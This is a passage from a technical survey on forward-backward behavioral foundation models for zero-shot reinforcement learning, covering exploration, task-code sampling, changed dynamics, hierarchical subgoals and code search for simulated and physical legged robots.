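*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) reports that such conservative versions do better overall than the originals on poor data and no worse on large, diverse data. On some tests they also beat an agent that had the task's rewards from the start. The penalty keeps the agent from trusting guesses, but it doesn't add the experience missing from the data.

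Good data coverage isn't enough either. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline FB model on all 30 million steps that Meta Motivo had collected, with the same number of updates. It performed substantially worse than the original. Unlike Meta Motivo, the offline model couldn't try out its own policies and find where its predictions were wrong.

### Collecting data without motion capture

An agent that gathers its own data can get stuck, because poor data lead to poor policies, which collect more poor data. Large motion collections exist for humans but not for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained FB on a simulated four-legged robot without such a collection. When the robot explored by acting on random codes, the variety of its behaviour stopped growing and it dragged its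 feet. Adding a term that favours natural movement stopped the dragging but reduced the variety further, probably because standing still scores well on that term.

Their solution is to aim for states the robot has rarely reached. The agent estimates the density q(s) of each state in its stored data, picks a state with probability proportional to

(q(s) + ε)^(−β)

and acts on the code B(s). With β = 1 and a negligible ε, a state with a tenth of the density is ten times as likely to become the next goal. This keeps pushing the robot towards the edge of what it can do and raises the entropy of the states it has reached.

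Hu and colleagues report that their method outperformed other exploration strategies on a range of simulated tasks, and the policies ran on a physical robot without further training. The method still involves some human guidance. The designers write the term for natural movement and can restrict the density estimate to the aspects of the state they consider relevant.

### Which codes to practise

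FB agents usually train their policies on codes drawn uniformly from a sphere. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these codes represent tasks on which all behaviours do about equally well.

Let ψ be the discounted features that a policy collects from its starting states, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of ψ across all policies. A policy's return on task z is ψ·z, so the variance of the return across policies is zᵀΣz. For a random z of length 1 in d dimensions, the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d, so the expected variance is the sum of Σ's eigenvalues divided by d. If behaviours differ in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the expected variance is 0.1 for d = 50 and 0.005 for d = 1,000.

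The lower variance alone proves little, because scaling up z would restore it, and scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. It becomes a problem if the errors in ψ are spread over all d directions, because a random z then picks up as much error as before but less of the difference between good and bad behaviour.

Bendib and colleagues instead take random segments of the recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features along each one and scale each sum to length 1. They fit a distribution to these vectors and draw the training codes from it. Across three simulated bodies and several ways of learning features, these codes beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and matched it in the other two, with an average gain of 20 per cent. With uniform sampling, scores often fell rapidly above 100 dimensions and were close to zero at 750 on the half-cheetah and the walker, whereas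 with the new codes they stayed fairly stable up to 1,000. Mixing in uniform codes generally made the results worse.

This result also weakens the previous section's evidence that rank is not the main limit on FB. Zheng and colleagues saw no consistent gain from more dimensions, but extra dimensions could have improved the representation while diluting the training signal.

The new codes are biased towards the recorded behaviours, so rare but possible ones get little practice. The tests also cover only locomotion, where the tasks tend to resemble the recorded movements.

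### Changed physics and hidden states

The methods so far assume that the body behaves as it did in training and that the agent can see its full state. Suppose half the recordings of the fork come from a version in which the turns are swapped, so that left leads to C and right to B. An FB model that can't tell the versions apart predicts 0.45 visits each to B and C after either turn, so it gives both turns the same value.

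Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found that plain FB fails in this way when the dynamics vary, because policies for different dynamics interfere with one another. They added a transformer that infers the current dynamics from recent experience, and gave each kind of dynamics its own region of the code space. Their method earned up to twice the returns of the baselines, including under dynamics absent from training. A stored model that covers several versions of the world therefore doesn't need to relearn a changed route, as long as the change resembles the variations it trained on.

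Hidden states cause two errors, which Jeen isolated by adding noise to the observations of a simulated walker. Noise in B's input makes the agent misidentify the task, because the task code is an average of B over rewarded states. Noise in the input to F and the policy doesn't affect the task code, but it makes the agent misidentify its current state. Jeen addresses both errors by giving each network a memory that summarises recent observations and actions. BFM-Zero similarly gives its policy a history of sensor readings.

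### Routes with several stages

Distant goals are hard for FB even when nothing is hidden, since small errors in F add up over a long route. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, split the route. The agent follows a policy π_w that heads for a subgoal w, and switches to a policy π for the actual task when it gets there. They show that the visits under this combined behaviour follow from ordinary successor measures:

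M^switch(s, s′) = M^w(s, s′) + ( M^w(s, w) / M^w(w, w) ) · ( M^π(w, s′) − M^w(w, s′) )

Here M^w gives the visits under π_w. The fraction is the expected discount for the time it takes to reach w, because every visit to w from s comes after the first arrival there. The formula starts with the visits under π_w, removes those that π_w would have made after reaching w, and adds those that π makes instead. Multiplying the result by a reward gives the value of the detour.

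This solves the example with the two shops and the distant room, where generalised policy improvement chose a shop worth 0.9. The value from the junction is 1.458. The junction is one step away, so the fraction is 0.9, and there is no reward on the way. Heading for the junction and then switching is worth 0.9 × 1.458 = 1.312, which is more than the shop's 0.9, so the agent should choose the junction as its subgoal.

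Their method, FBπ-Switch, learns one policy that picks subgoals by this criterion and another that carries them out. The table gives the success rates of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, averaged over five runs. HIQL also uses subgoals and is built specifically for reaching goals.

| Maze | FB | FB with subgoals | FBπ-Switch without subgoals | FBπ-Switch | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47% | 50% | 70% | 87% | 93% |
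| Large | 21% | 20% | 37% | 66% | 73% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| With teleports | 25% | 13% | 29% | 40% | 42% |

Subgoals helped FBπ-Switch but did almost nothing for ordinary FB. The researchers traced this to FB's low-level policy, which couldn't reliably walk the robot to each subgoal. Keeping FB's subgoals but using FBπ-Switch's low-level policy raised success in the large maze by 90 per cent. On tasks with rewards in several regions of a maze, FBπ-Switch had the best average return of the methods tested. In practice, the researchers had to drop one term of the formula because the rewards collected before reaching the subgoal were hard to estimate. No method solved the giant maze.

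### Goals that the code can't express

Some failures come from B's input. BFM-Zero measures the body relative to the robot's own position and heading, so a code can specify a crouch but not where in the room to crouch. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that its B also receives information only about the robot's own body. A reward for opening a door or moving a cube depends on objects outside B's input, so averaging r(s)B(s) can't capture it.

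In *BeJEPA*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained BFM-Zero with the missing inputs, world position and heading, but their own method still had 61.7 per cent lower position error in 20-second tracking tests. Their method predicts both the next state's features and the discounted features of later states. Part of its advantage may come from refining its actions with a short prediction at every step.

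Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *S-BFM*, kept FB but trained another network to reconstruct the robot's position and heading from the code, so that the code had to retain them. They then trained a controller that sees only the goal and the time remaining, and learns by copying a teacher that follows a complete recorded motion. On fixed goals, the robot reached the target in 74.6 per cent of trials, against 43.5 per cent for BeJEPA, and its average distance from the target over the last five seconds was 0.26 metres, against 1.67. The researchers used their own reproduction of BeJEPA, without its step-by-step refinement, which probably widened the gap. Their robot held the goal for five seconds in only 35.2 per cent of trials.

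To handle uneven ground, *P-BFM* (2026) gives the policy observations of the terrain, while the code still specifies what the robot should do. This works when the surroundings only affect how the robot carries out a task. If the task is about an object in the surroundings, such as opening a door, the code must represent that object.

### Searching for a better code

Asadulaev and colleagues searched for better codes using recorded data, but an agent can also search by trying codes out. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original code, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then repeatedly tried a batch of codes, kept the best and drew the next batch around them. With the resulting code, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. In a second test, with altered friction, searching over a sequence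 of codes reduced the tracking error of a leap by about 29 per cent.

Such a search can use any measurable reward, including one for opening a door, because it scores what each policy actually does. But it can only find behaviour that some code already produces. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports gains of 10 to 40 per cent over the original codes within a few tens of episodes, which suggests that there are often better policies close to the original ones.

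The search needs many more episodes when the aim is broader. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, search for a large collection of different good behaviours for one task, so that a robot with a damaged leg, for example, could switch to a behaviour that doesn't use that leg. Searching over codes of 50 numbers succeeded on tasks with rare rewards where searching over network weights found almost nothing. But each run took 200,000 episodes, or 100 to 200 million steps, several times as many steps as Meta Motivo needed for all its training. Li and colleagues searched for their codes in simulation, where a fall does no damage, but that requires someone to know the new weight or friction well enough to simulate it.
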